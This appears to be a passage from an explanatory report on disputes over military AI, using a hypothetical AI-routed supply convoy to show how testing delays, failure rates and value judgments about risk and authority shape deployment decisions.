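One way to separate the two is to ask whether a perfectly reliable system would change someone's mind. Such a system would remove Anthropic's stated objection to supplying a model for autonomous weapons, at least with proper oversight, but not its objection to mass surveillance. It would resolve the Red Cross's concern about unpredictable effects, but not its ethical objection to machines that target people. It would not change Slotkin's position on nuclear weapons.

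The case for deploying quickly depends heavily on what would happen during the delay. Suppose more testing would take 180 days, the convoy would run once a day, and each delivery would save half a life on average. If no supplies could reach the clinic without the AI system, waiting would lead to 90 deaths. If drivers using ordinary maps would complete nine deliveries in ten, it would lead to nine.

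The decision also depends on how often the system fails once the opponent adapts. Suppose an average of 0.4 people die in each encounter with an unexpected roadblock. If the AI system adds such encounters on 2 percent of missions, it causes 1.4 deaths over the same period, and deploying now saves lives compared with either using ordinary maps or sending nothing. If the opponent learns to fool it on 30 percent of missions, it causes about 22 deaths, and deploying is worse than using ordinary maps but still better than sending nothing. A limited trial that measures both figures could settle much of the disagreement over whether to deploy quickly or test more, provided the opponent doesn't wait until the trial is over to adapt.

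The calculation treats a driver's life and a patient's life as interchangeable, which is a value judgment. People who accept every number may still refuse to impose a new risk on drivers who have not consented. They may also disagree about who should make the choice. The White House memorandum gives that authority to the military chain of command, Anthropic claimed the right to decide what its product is fit for, and some in Congress want the limits set by law.

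What to do when evidence is missing also depends on values. The Red Cross would keep an unpredictable weapon out of use until its users can foresee the effects, whereas the January strategy puts the burden on those who want to wait. For the convoy, the owner's tolerance of casualties on one mission in 250 is also a value judgment. The assurance case should record who accepted that figure, on whose behalf, and whether the drivers and the clinic had a say.
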